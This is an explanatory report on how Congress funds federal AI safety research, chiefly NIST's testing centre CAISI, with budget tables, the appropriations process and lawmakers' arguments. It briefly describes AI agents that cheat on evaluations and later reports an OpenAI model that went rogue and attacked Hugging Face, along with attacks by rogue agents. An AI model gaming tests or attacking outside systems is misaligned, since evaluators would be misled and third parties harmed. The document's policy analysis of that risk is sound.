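# Congressional Funding for AI Safety Research and Whether Government Can Usefully Pay for It

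## What federal AI safety research is and how Congress pays for it

The United States Congress pays for a modest amount of research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The money goes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation (NSF), two research agencies that serve the military and the intelligence services, and the Department of Energy. NIST also houses a small testing center for AI models, CAISI, which has had three names since 2023. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether this spending does any good and whether Congress should increase it.

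AI safety research is the study of whether AI systems behave as intended and how to prevent serious harm from them. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior by examining its internal computations. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving well when conditions change or someone attacks it. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior, before or after release. Oversight is how people supervise and correct a system. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

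### Safety research and its neighbors

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of CAISI under its newest name, features a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that cheat on evaluations. This is a clear case of safety research because if an agent can score well without doing the task, the score overstates what it can do and misleads anyone relying on the test to judge danger.

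Three other activities sit close by in the same agencies' budgets, and a careless count of federal "AI safety" money will sweep them in.

General AI research aims to make AI more capable or to put it to use. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the Department of Energy is building a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities and scientific data with AI. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing. NIST (2026) has joined the mission through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. The purpose of this work is to speed up science, though some of it may also teach people something about safety.

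A technical standard is an agreed, written way of doing something that many organizations can follow. Members of NIST's AI consortium, which is made up of outside companies, universities and other bodies, are working on "zero drafts" of standards for AI testing. NIST gives these early texts to the private groups that run the standards process, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Standards work is the hardest to separate from safety research, because it makes little sense to standardize a test before anyone knows whether it measures anything.

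Enforcement is easier to separate from safety research. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. Its officers look for violations and do not study how models behave. CAISI has no such rules to enforce, and its agreements with AI developers are voluntary.

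### Who does the research

NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. Its staff do much of its AI research in its own laboratories, and CAISI works the same way. According to NIST's list of the center's work, CAISI staff have evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested a model before its release jointly with the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart.

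NSF funds outside scientists and engineers, mostly at universities, through competitive grants. *Super Intelligence*, NSF's page on its AI program, puts the agency's AI investments at over $700 million a year, but that figure covers all of AI, including the general-purpose National AI Research Institutes.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its intelligence counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), buy research from companies and universities, mainly by contract, and have no large laboratories of their own. ExecutiveGov reports that IARPA is working with NIST on language model failings that matter to intelligence analysts, including flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information.

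The Department of Energy owns national laboratories but hires contractors to run them, so the labs' research is both in-house and contracted. The department also gives grants to outside scientists. Most of its large AI spending goes to general research like the Genesis Mission, though CAISI is supposed to coordinate with the department on evaluation methods.

Each of these arrangements can fail for a different reason. An in-house center has to compete with AI companies for staff. A grant program depends on its reviewers to pick good proposals, and a contract works best when the agency can specify in advance what it wants to buy.

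### Three names for one center

According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Officials likewise said the name dropped "safety" because the center was turning toward innovation and standards. Others thought less had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy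 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, carried a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the center into law, has said the two versions had "many of the same functions."

The current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came in autumn 2026. An executive order of September 29 had directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence"; NSF cites the order as the reason for rewording its own pages. The new name for the center was in use by October 12, when a news item, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, reported a plan to move three of its officials. (For simplicity, the name CAISI covers all three periods here.)

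The second renaming appears to be a change of vocabulary, since the 2025 and 2026 task lists have the same six items in the same order, in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI." The tasks are also broader than safety research. Testing a model for its ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon fits the definition, but assessing the state of international competition or guarding American firms against burdensome foreign regulation does not. Even money known to have reached CAISI may therefore not have paid for safety research.

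### From the President's request to an agency's plan

Federal programs depend on two kinds of law. An authorization creates a program and may set a spending ceiling, but does not provide money. An appropriation provides money to an agency for a fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30.

Congress can authorize far more than it appropriates. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, it authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027. President Trump requested $4.0 billion for that year, about a fifth as much, and the authorization did not prevent him from doing so. Some authorizations include no figure at all. In *42 U.S.C. § 18937*, Congress directs the head of NIST to keep supporting the development of AI, but leaves the amount to the annual spending bills. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 for a bill that would have NIST run a pilot program on documenting AI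 models, but authorizing the pilot would not fund it.

Fiscal 2026 is the latest year for which the whole funding process can be traced. It began with the President's request, which Congress is free to ignore. Trump asked for a cut of $150 million to NIST's research and standards work. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then each wrote a commerce, justice and science bill, which funds both NIST and NSF. The House committee approved its version on September 10, 2025, at a total $12.8 billion above the President's request, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Senate committee rejected the proposed NIST cut and included $1.605 billion for the agency in its bill. Each bill came with a committee report, such as the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272*, in which members explain how they want agencies to use the money.

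The House and Senate had not agreed when the fiscal year began on October 1, and the government shut down. Congress ended the shutdown with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually with funding near the previous year's level, until a full appropriation passes. This one ran to January 30, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 5371*. Negotiators released a compromise on January 5. The House passed it 397 to 28, the Senate passed it 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on January 23.

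The act funds NIST's research account with a single sum of $1,249,239,000. Members of Congress reserved $405.3 million of that for particular projects, which left roughly $844 million for everything else the account supports. The instructions about AI are in the explanatory statement, a companion document that the negotiators wrote to divide up the lump sums. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect as one from a House-Senate conference committee. Agencies traditionally treat such a statement as an instruction, although its details are not part of the law's text.

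Agencies have good reason to comply. The same appropriators write next year's bill, and for fiscal 2026 they required a spending plan from each agency by March 9, 45 days after enactment on January 23. Agencies also needed the committees' approval before cutting a listed program or moving its money elsewhere, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of the deal. A research manager who waited for the approved plan before hiring anyone had less than seven months of the fiscal year left.

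Fiscal 2027 appropriations are also late. Trump signed a continuing resolution on September 2, 2026, that expires on December 11. It keeps agencies largely at fiscal 2026 levels, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that by November 30 the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. Another stopgap looks likely. The White House has suggested one lasting to March 31, while some Democrats want it to end in February, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). The administration has asked Congress to attach exceptions, called "anomalies," for priorities such as missile defense. Unless Congress adds one for CAISI, the increase the administration requested for the center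 will probably have to wait for a full-year bill.

### A floor and a ceiling

For fiscal 2026, the negotiators wrote that NIST should have "no less than $55,000,000" for its AI research and measurement science, and that "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The first phrase sets a minimum, but the second sets only a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee CAISI any money.

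"No less than" sets a floor. NIST has to put at least $55 million into AI research, and it may add more from the rest of its account. "Up to" sets a ceiling. NIST may put as much as $10 million into the CAISI work, and it could put in $2 million, or nothing, without breaching those words. On the natural reading, the CAISI money is a part of the $55 million and not an addition to it. A few invented budgets show how the phrases combine:

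| NIST's AI research in total | Part spent through CAISI | Does it fit the instructions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $55 million | nothing | Yes |
| $70 million | $10 million | Yes |
| $50 million | $10 million | No, the total is under the floor |
| $60 million | $15 million | No, the CAISI part is over the ceiling |

Congress protected funding for NIST's AI research as a whole and let the agency decide CAISI's share, so it would be an overstatement for a press release to say that Congress "provided $10 million for CAISI."

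NIST seems to have planned for close to the full amount. The House Science Committee lists $56.0 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, just over the floor. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested an extra $16.053 million to bring CAISI to $27 million, which implies a starting point of $10.947 million. That equals $10 million plus the $0.947 million in base adjustments in the same request. This suggests that officials treated the ceiling as the center's budget, though these figures show only planned spending.

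Neither phrase, as quoted, includes the word "safety." The $55 million can pay for standards and general measurement work as well as research on dangerous behavior, so it is best treated as an upper bound on what Congress guaranteed for safety research at NIST that year.

### Four questions inside one

The question of whether government can usefully pay for AI safety research combines four separate questions, and answering one of them settles less of the overall question than it seems to.

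Some of this research might happen without federal money, because AI companies employ safety researchers and have their own reasons to want models that behave as intended. A federal grant gives the public nothing new if it pays for a study that a company would have run and published anyway.

Whether the work is worth its cost depends on how much harm AI systems might do, how likely that harm is, and how far research could reduce it. All three are disputed, and people who agree that companies neglect an area of research can still differ greatly over how much to spend on it.

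Funding may not produce good research, even on important and neglected problems, particularly in a young field where even the tests are open to cheating. A larger budget does not proportionally increase the number of good ideas or of people able to pursue them.

Some agencies may be better able to manage AI safety research than others. Agencies have to hire staff, choose projects and get access to frontier models, with money that may arrive months late and under priorities that a new administration can rewrite. If CAISI could not recruit the staff it needs, that would be an argument against giving it a larger budget, but not much of one against NSF grants to university laboratories.

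## How much Congress has appropriated

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. NIST's wider AI research program, which includes the center, had $51 million in fiscal 2025 and $56 million in fiscal 2026. The Trump administration has requested $73 million for that program in fiscal 2027, including $27 million for CAISI, and Congress has not yet decided. Other agencies also pay for AI safety research, but their budgets do not show how much.

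### Plans and authorizations before 2024

Safety became a stated aim of federal AI research in October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across agencies, published the first national AI research plan. One of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The plan provided no money, so agencies that wanted to follow it had to use their existing budgets.

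Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the annual defense authorization law, which took effect in January 2021. According to the House Science Committee, the act directs agencies to support AI research and development. It also directs NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The act authorizes spending on this work but appropriates no money for it.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated money for semiconductors, including $50 million for NSF in each of fiscal 2026 and 2027 to train the chip workforce. In the same act, Congress again only authorized spending on AI research.

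### The figures, 2024 to 2027

Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. "Laboratories" means NIST's research account, excluding the local projects that members of Congress add to it. A dash means the amount is unconfirmed.

| Fiscal year and item | Request | House | Senate | Enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024: CAISI | None; not yet created | — | — | Up to 10 |
| 2025: CAISI | — | — | — | Up to 10 |
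| 2025: NIST AI research | Increase of 47.7 | — | — | 51.0 |
| 2025: NIST laboratories | 975.0 | — | — | 857.2 |
| 2025: NIST in total | 1,498.5 | — | — | 1,157.0 |
| 2026: CAISI | — | — | — | Up to 10 |
| 2026: NIST AI research | — | — | — | At least 55 (NIST lists 56.0) |
| 2026: NIST laboratories | About 707 | About 707 | — | 843.9 |
| 2026: NIST in total | About 832 | 1,280 | 1,605 | 1,847.1 |
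| 2027: CAISI | 27.0 | — | — | Pending |
| 2027: NIST AI research | 73.0 | — | — | Pending |
| 2027: NIST laboratories | 729.2 | 725.4 | — | Pending |
| 2027: NIST in total | 853.9 | 1,299.8 | About 1,100 | Pending |

Most of these numbers come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). The fiscal 2026 figures marked "about" come from subtraction, as explained below in the discussion of that year.

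### Fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the $47.7 million request

Appropriators first wrote the $10 million limit into the explanatory statement for fiscal 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. They never agreed on a regular bill for fiscal 2025. Instead, a full-year continuing resolution that became law on March 15, 2025, extended the 2024 arrangement through September, according to a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). The center's second $10 million therefore repeated the first, and Congress did not decide anew how much the center needed.

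The same law did not fund the largest request so far, which was $47.7 million for AI at NIST in fiscal 2025. That figure also turns up in arguments about other years' budgets. The Biden administration made the request in March 2024, in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), under the title "Meeting the National Need for Artificial Intelligence Research, Testing, and Standards." It would have added the $47.7 million to existing AI spending and paid for 44 new positions.

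The mix-up over years is understandable. The Public Knowledge letter, sent to appropriators in May 2025, referred to "the upcoming fiscal year," meaning 2026, but NIST had not yet submitted a budget for that year. The letter therefore repeated the agency's latest request, a $47.7 million increase, though a different administration had made it. That increase would have nearly doubled the $51.0 million that NIST's AI program ended up with for fiscal 2025.

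NIST did not use all of the $51.0 million in fiscal 2025. It obligated $38.2 million for AI, meaning that it signed contracts, paid salaries or otherwise committed that much. NIST can carry some research money over because the money does not expire when the fiscal year ends in September. For fiscal 2026 it planned to obligate $70.0 million, against a new appropriation of $56.0 million. The appropriation is therefore an imprecise measure of the program's activity in a given year. It was a third higher than obligations in fiscal 2025 and a fifth lower than planned obligations in fiscal 2026.

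Congress did not pass the full-year law until more than five months into the 2025 fiscal year, and a new administration was rewriting the center's purpose at the time. Either could have slowed NIST's spending, so the 2025 shortfall does not prove that the agency cannot absorb more AI money.

### Fiscal 2026: a bigger total and smaller laboratories

The Trump administration proposed cutting NIST by $325 million from its 2025 level, MeriTalk reported. The research part of the cut was $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a summary of the final deal written from the Democratic side. That leaves $175 million, which is exactly the yearly budget of the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that advises small manufacturers. So the proposal was most likely a $150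 million cut to research plus the end of that program. (MeriTalk gives the research cut as $125 million, which would leave $25 million unaccounted for.)

The House subcommittee in charge of the bill in effect accepted the cut to NIST's research, but funding for local projects obscured it. The subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST, which MeriTalk described as an increase of nearly $123 million, but nearly $273 million of the total was for local projects. Without those projects, NIST's laboratories would have had about $707 million, some $150 million less than in 2025 and the same level the administration appears to have requested.

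Congress finally enacted $1.847 billion for NIST, 60 percent more than the year before. Local projects account for nearly all of the difference. These are earmarks: sums that members reserve for named recipients, usually in their own states and districts. They have grown so large that the American Institute of Physics leaves them out of most figures in its budget tracker, AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026). Using the breakdown by Gates and Szakal, NIST's budget for the two years looks like this, in millions of dollars:

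| Part of NIST's budget | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Maintenance and repair of NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Local research projects | 0 | 405.3 |
| Local construction projects | 0 | 257.9 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 |

Funding for NIST's laboratories, where it does its AI research, fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6 percent. The only part of NIST's own budget that grew was building upkeep. Within the laboratory budget, funding for AI rose by $5 million, while the limit for CAISI stayed at $10 million for the third year.

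According to the Senate committee's summary, the 2026 law provides $1.25 billion for research in fields such as AI and quantum science, but almost a third of that is earmarks. In an April 2026 letter asking for more money, the coalition convened by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) likewise presented CAISI's $10 million as part of NIST's $1.85 billion budget, of which it is about 0.5 percent. CAISI's funding is 1.2 percent of the laboratories' budget, which is also small, but only this figure compares CAISI with money that NIST could have moved to it.

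### Fiscal 2027: more for CAISI and less for nearly everything else

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the 2026 amount. The White House said the $993 million cut was meant to reduce "wasteful spending at NIST," according to Government Executive (2026), but two-thirds of the cut, $663.2 million, comes from 2026 earmarks expiring. The administration would also close the Hollings program and cut laboratory funding by $114.7 million and repairs by $40.2 million.

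AI is the only research program at NIST that would grow. Compared with 2026 funding adjusted for inflation, quantum science would lose $29.5 million, biotechnology $20.4 million, cybersecurity and privacy $4.5 million, and fundamental and applied measurement science $52.9 million. AI would gain $16.053 million, all of it for CAISI. NIST divides the increase into two parts:

- About $11 million is for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security.
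- About $5 million is for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values."

NIST would use the increase to add 34 positions. It expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five by fiscal 2029. Only $5.1 million of the increase would cover pay and benefits in the first year, when many of the new staff would still be arriving. The rest would go to expenses such as research contracts, equipment and outside services.

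The budget submission shows CAISI's total growing from $11 million to $27 million, while the slides by Gates and Szakal show it growing to $28 million. The slides seem to count the $0.947 million inflation adjustment twice, since the $11 million starting point already includes it, so $27 million is the safer figure.

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), reported on May 15, provides $1.0 billion for NIST's research account, including $274.6 million for local projects. This leaves $725.4 million for the laboratories, nearly $4 million less than the President requested. The committee kept the Hollings program, which explains much of the gap between its $1.3 billion total for NIST and the administration's request.

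The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill (2026) is dated November 12. The committee would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to its Republican members' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary doesn't specify how much of this is for local projects, so it is unclear whether the laboratories would get more than under the House bill.

How much either committee wants for CAISI is unconfirmed. H.R. 8845 funds NIST's research as a lump sum, with no separate line for the center. A figure for CAISI would normally appear in the document that accompanies each chamber's bill, which is House Report 119-652 in the House and the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* in the Senate. The committees' public summaries do not mention CAISI.

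The House total does allow one inference. The administration's request for the laboratories already includes both the CAISI increase and the proposed cuts to NIST's other research. Since the committee gave the laboratories nearly $4 million less than that, it could fully fund the increase only by cutting the other research slightly more than the administration proposed. In other words, a bigger CAISI would come largely at the expense of quantum science, biotechnology and basic measurement. (A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call (2026) reported.)

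In the meantime, the continuing resolution funds NIST at its 2026 rate. Under the text the Senate Appropriations Committee published as the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), agencies may not start projects that had no money in 2026 and should take "only the most limited funding action" needed to continue existing work. The text's special provisions for the Commerce Department cover the 2030 census, a weather satellite system and a broadband program, but not NIST.

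CAISI had money in 2026, so it can keep operating under the stopgap. At a yearly rate of $10 million, it gets about $2.0 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11, compared with $5.3 million at the requested $27 million. The difference is not huge, but it grows with every further stopgap, and a manager can't responsibly hire 34 people with money that Congress has not appropriated.

### Why there is no single federal total

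The federal budget does not include a total for AI safety research spending, and calculating one is difficult from the start.

NSF is the biggest obstacle to totaling these appropriations because it probably funds much of the university work. Its overall budget is clear. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion, the House committee approved $7.0 billion, the Senate committee approved $9.0 billion, and Congress enacted $8.75 billion, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested just under $4.0 billion. The Senate committee's draft has $8.8 billion, and the House figure is again $7 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*.

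Even figures at this level are easy to get wrong. The Senate Appropriations Committee described NSF's main research account for 2026 as level with 2025, while COSSA, a specialist group, reported a 14 percent cut. Both put the 2026 amount at about $7.18 billion, but COSSA compared it with a 2025 figure of $8.35 billion. A table from the House Science Committee shows that this figure includes $1.17 billion for science education, which Congress funds through a separate account. Without the education money, the 2025 amount was also $7.18 billion, so the Senate committee was right. AI safety has no account of its own, so a figure for it deserves much more suspicion.

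NSF reports its spending on AI as a whole. The administration requested $655.2 million for fiscal 2027, less than NSF planned to spend in 2025. The agency gave no comparable estimate for 2026. Apart from a small grant program for safe machine learning, NSF does not mark which AI grants are about safety, so someone would have to read the grants and decide. Two careful readers could classify the same grant differently. For example, a university project to keep a car's vision system working in heavy snow is robustness research that could prevent deaths, but it is also ordinary engineering that a carmaker might call product quality. NSF funds many projects of this kind.

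Congress provided NSF with $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computers they could not otherwise afford. This money is not reserved for safety research either, since safety researchers share the program with researchers working on almost anything else involving AI.

AI safety spending by the defense and intelligence agencies is harder still to count. DARPA budgets by broad military research program, and the reliability of an AI system is usually one of several goals within a program. The intelligence agencies do not publish IARPA's budget. The House Science Committee notes that a 2025 law outside the annual spending bills gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and gave the department's nuclear security agency $115 million for AI in national security work.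 Together these sums are more than 26 times CAISI's limit. Both would be included in a count of federal AI money, but neither is for safety research as such.

NIST has the clearest figures, but even there the total depends on what is counted. For fiscal 2026, it is $10 million if only CAISI is included and $56 million if the entire AI program is. The difference funds substantive work. NIST (2026) lists its Information Technology Laboratory beside CAISI as a home of its AI efforts, which also cover testing, guidelines and standards. NIST planned to obligate $70 million, a more useful figure for measuring activity than appropriations. A stricter count could fall below $10 million, since not all of CAISI's tasks are safety research.

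Funding for the same agency in the same year can correctly be reported as either $70 million or less than $10 million, depending on what is counted. A total for the whole government would repeat this problem across agencies and mostly reflect the choices of the person who compiled it. The best option is to quote NIST's two figures, $10 million and $56 million, and say what each includes.

### The scale of the spending

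By either figure, the amounts are tiny next to what the industry spends. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to a count reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is $72,500 for every dollar of CAISI's $10 million.

The ratio is weak evidence that CAISI's budget is too small. The companies' capital spending buys data centers, chips and other equipment, much of it for cloud computing and other business that has little to do with testing frontier models. A testing center doesn't need to build data centers, and its costs depend on how many models it tests and how thoroughly. Even if Congress granted the full $27 million the administration requested, the companies would still be spending almost $27,000 for every dollar of the center's budget.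 A fairer comparison would be with what AI companies spend on safety research, but they do not report that separately in their accounts.

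## The reasons given in Congress for and against the money

Lawmakers who want more money for CAISI usually cite competition with China, national security, or the danger that people will lose control of AI systems. Skeptics worry about the federal budget and regulation. Most of these arguments concern testing, technical standards or rules for companies. Few lawmakers have made a case for research itself, and the reasons for testing AI models may not justify funding the science behind the tests.

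### Leadership over China and in standards

In an April 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 26 organizations asked House appropriators to raise NIST's AI funding above its 2026 level. They argued that NIST's work on interpretability, testing, security and evaluation was vital to "maintaining the United States' edge" in AI.

A similar coalition had led with a different reason a year earlier. In the May 2025 letter published by Public Knowledge, the signatories wanted the money to help prevent misuse of AI by people who threaten public safety and national security. Other parts of the two letters are nearly identical, including a passage on measuring the "capabilities, limitations, and potential risks" of AI systems. In between, the Trump administration had taken "safety" out of the institute's name and published its AI Action Plan, which the 2026 signatories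 invoked. The advocates seem to have kept their program and changed the sales pitch. (Anthropic, the only leading AI developer to sign the first letter, did not sign the second.)

Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, also linked CAISI to American leadership in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* in June 2026. He noted that American AI companies raised about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total. He meant this as a sign of strength, but it weakens the argument, because a lead that rests on that much private money does not obviously depend on whether CAISI gets $10 million or $27 million.

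The argument is stronger for standards. If foreign buyers and governments adopt tests that Americans wrote, American companies will sell to them more easily. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have NIST and the Department of Energy lead the effort to get American standards adopted abroad, forming coalitions with friendly governments and excluding China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

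Justifying safety research as a way to stay ahead of China takes an extra step, such as the claim that customers will prefer systems whose behavior they can predict. The claim may be true, but a lawmaker who cares only about that goal has at least as good a reason to fund faster chips or the Genesis Mission. This reasoning tends to make safety one item among many, as it was in the Senate AI roadmap that four senators led by Chuck Schumer published in May 2024. The senators called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI innovation, and the long list of work they supported included NIST's testing and the AI Safety Institute.

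### Testing for national security

The narrower security argument is that some dangerous abilities are difficult for outsiders to test because the relevant knowledge is secret. A private tester can ask a model about nuclear weapons but may not be allowed to know whether the answer is right. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November 2026 that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

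The same reasoning underlies the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), which would write CAISI into law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Companies could sign voluntary agreements with the center for classified and unclassified evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The center would also work on defenses against attacks on AI models, such as tampering, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and extraction (copying a model by querying it many times).

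Supporters can also point to CAISI's existing work. At a January 2026 hearing, Obernolte praised the center's report on the national security implications of DeepSeek and called the center a hub for technical AI expertise within the government (Lima-Strong, 2026).

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A leading developer should know what serious testing requires, but it also gains if taxpayers cover some of the cost of checking its products or if a federal test reassures its customers. OpenAI's request is therefore weak evidence of how much money CAISI needs, though it is better evidence against the idea that the whole industry sees the center as a burden.

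National security is a strong reason for the government to do its own testing. It is a less direct reason for research, since a test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon without showing why, or how to build a model that would not. Testing and research overlap in the design of tests. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force that Obernolte co-led recommended strengthening the science of AI evaluation, which is a form of research.

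### Losing control of AI systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. At a House Science Committee hearing the next day, Obernolte called the attack a "loss of control at OpenAI" and said it showed how urgent CAISI's mission is, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

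Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went further in September by asking Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal program that would assess and monitor AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and argued that recent attacks by groups of rogue agents had left no doubt that such agents could do serious damage.

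Other members worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Kuo (2026) reports in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was concerned at the July hearing that a small, insular group was steering this work. In June, the House Science Committee had adopted an amendment from Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, directing CAISI to track trends in autonomous AI research.

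The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that an AI system can do harm its developer did not intend, and that a leading company can fail to contain its own model. It is much weaker evidence that a better-funded CAISI would have prevented the attack. The center tests models that developers volunteer, and it has no power to supervise how a company runs them internally. The incident most directly supports the case for research on how to keep agents within set limits and notice quickly when they leave them.

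### The case for research itself

The Trump administration made one of the clearest arguments for safety research in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, although it did not use that label. The plan recommended a program led by DARPA, with CAISI and NSF as partners, on interpretability, robustness against attack and methods for controlling AI systems. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The administration was concerned that nobody can safely rely on such a system in defense or other work where lives are at stake.

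This reason is about usefulness, so it does not require believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. A general who does not worry about an AI takeover still wants to know whether a targeting system will behave consistently. The plan provided no money, however, so agencies still needed appropriations to carry it out.

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, amended H.R. 9363 to add research on explaining and interpreting frontier models, according to her office's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). The original text had mentioned interpretability only as a subject for standards and guidelines. The committee adopted her amendment by voice vote.

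Obernolte has argued for public research because he fears that, as advanced AI needs ever more computing power, research on it "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies," Roll Call reported. He wants to make the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource permanent so that universities can keep taking part.

### H.R. 9363 and the withdrawn $100 million

Lawmakers have been trying to write the center into law since 2024. That September the House Science Committee, then chaired by Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, considered nine AI bills. One was H.R. 9497, Obernolte's first attempt, which never became law. Lucas praised the nine bills as "strong support for advancing AI" in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*.

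Another proposal in April 2026, the American Leadership in AI Act, would have required NIST to establish the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations," according to the text on the legislation-tracking site BillSponsor. Under that condition, the center could have been made permanent and still received no funding.

Obernolte and Trahan's June 4 draft proposed authorizing more, $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the 269-page draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had jurisdiction over it, so the two representatives split it into separate bills. Two weeks later Obernolte introduced the part on CAISI as H.R. 9363, with only $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, which reduced the total from $300 million over three years to $120 million over six.

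When the House Science Committee took up the bill on June 25, Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million. He said the center would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew the amendment because it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed, Roll Call reported. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0, with the $20 million unchanged.

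Oddly, the committee's leaders wanted more money. Babin supported the increase and thought the figure should perhaps be even higher. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Babin said the committee should wait so as not to "undermine future progress on the bill." He probably had members outside the committee in mind, since nobody on it had voted no, but he did not name any opponents.

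At the July 22 hearing Obernolte returned to the larger figure and said the center would need "closer to $100 million a year." The Hugging Face attack had made his case more urgent in the month since the markup. He cited the importance of the mission and the growing workload but gave no public count of the staff, computers and tests that $100 million would buy, so the figure is best read as a rough judgment of how much the center needs. It is ten times CAISI's current limit and nearly four times what the administration requested for 2027.

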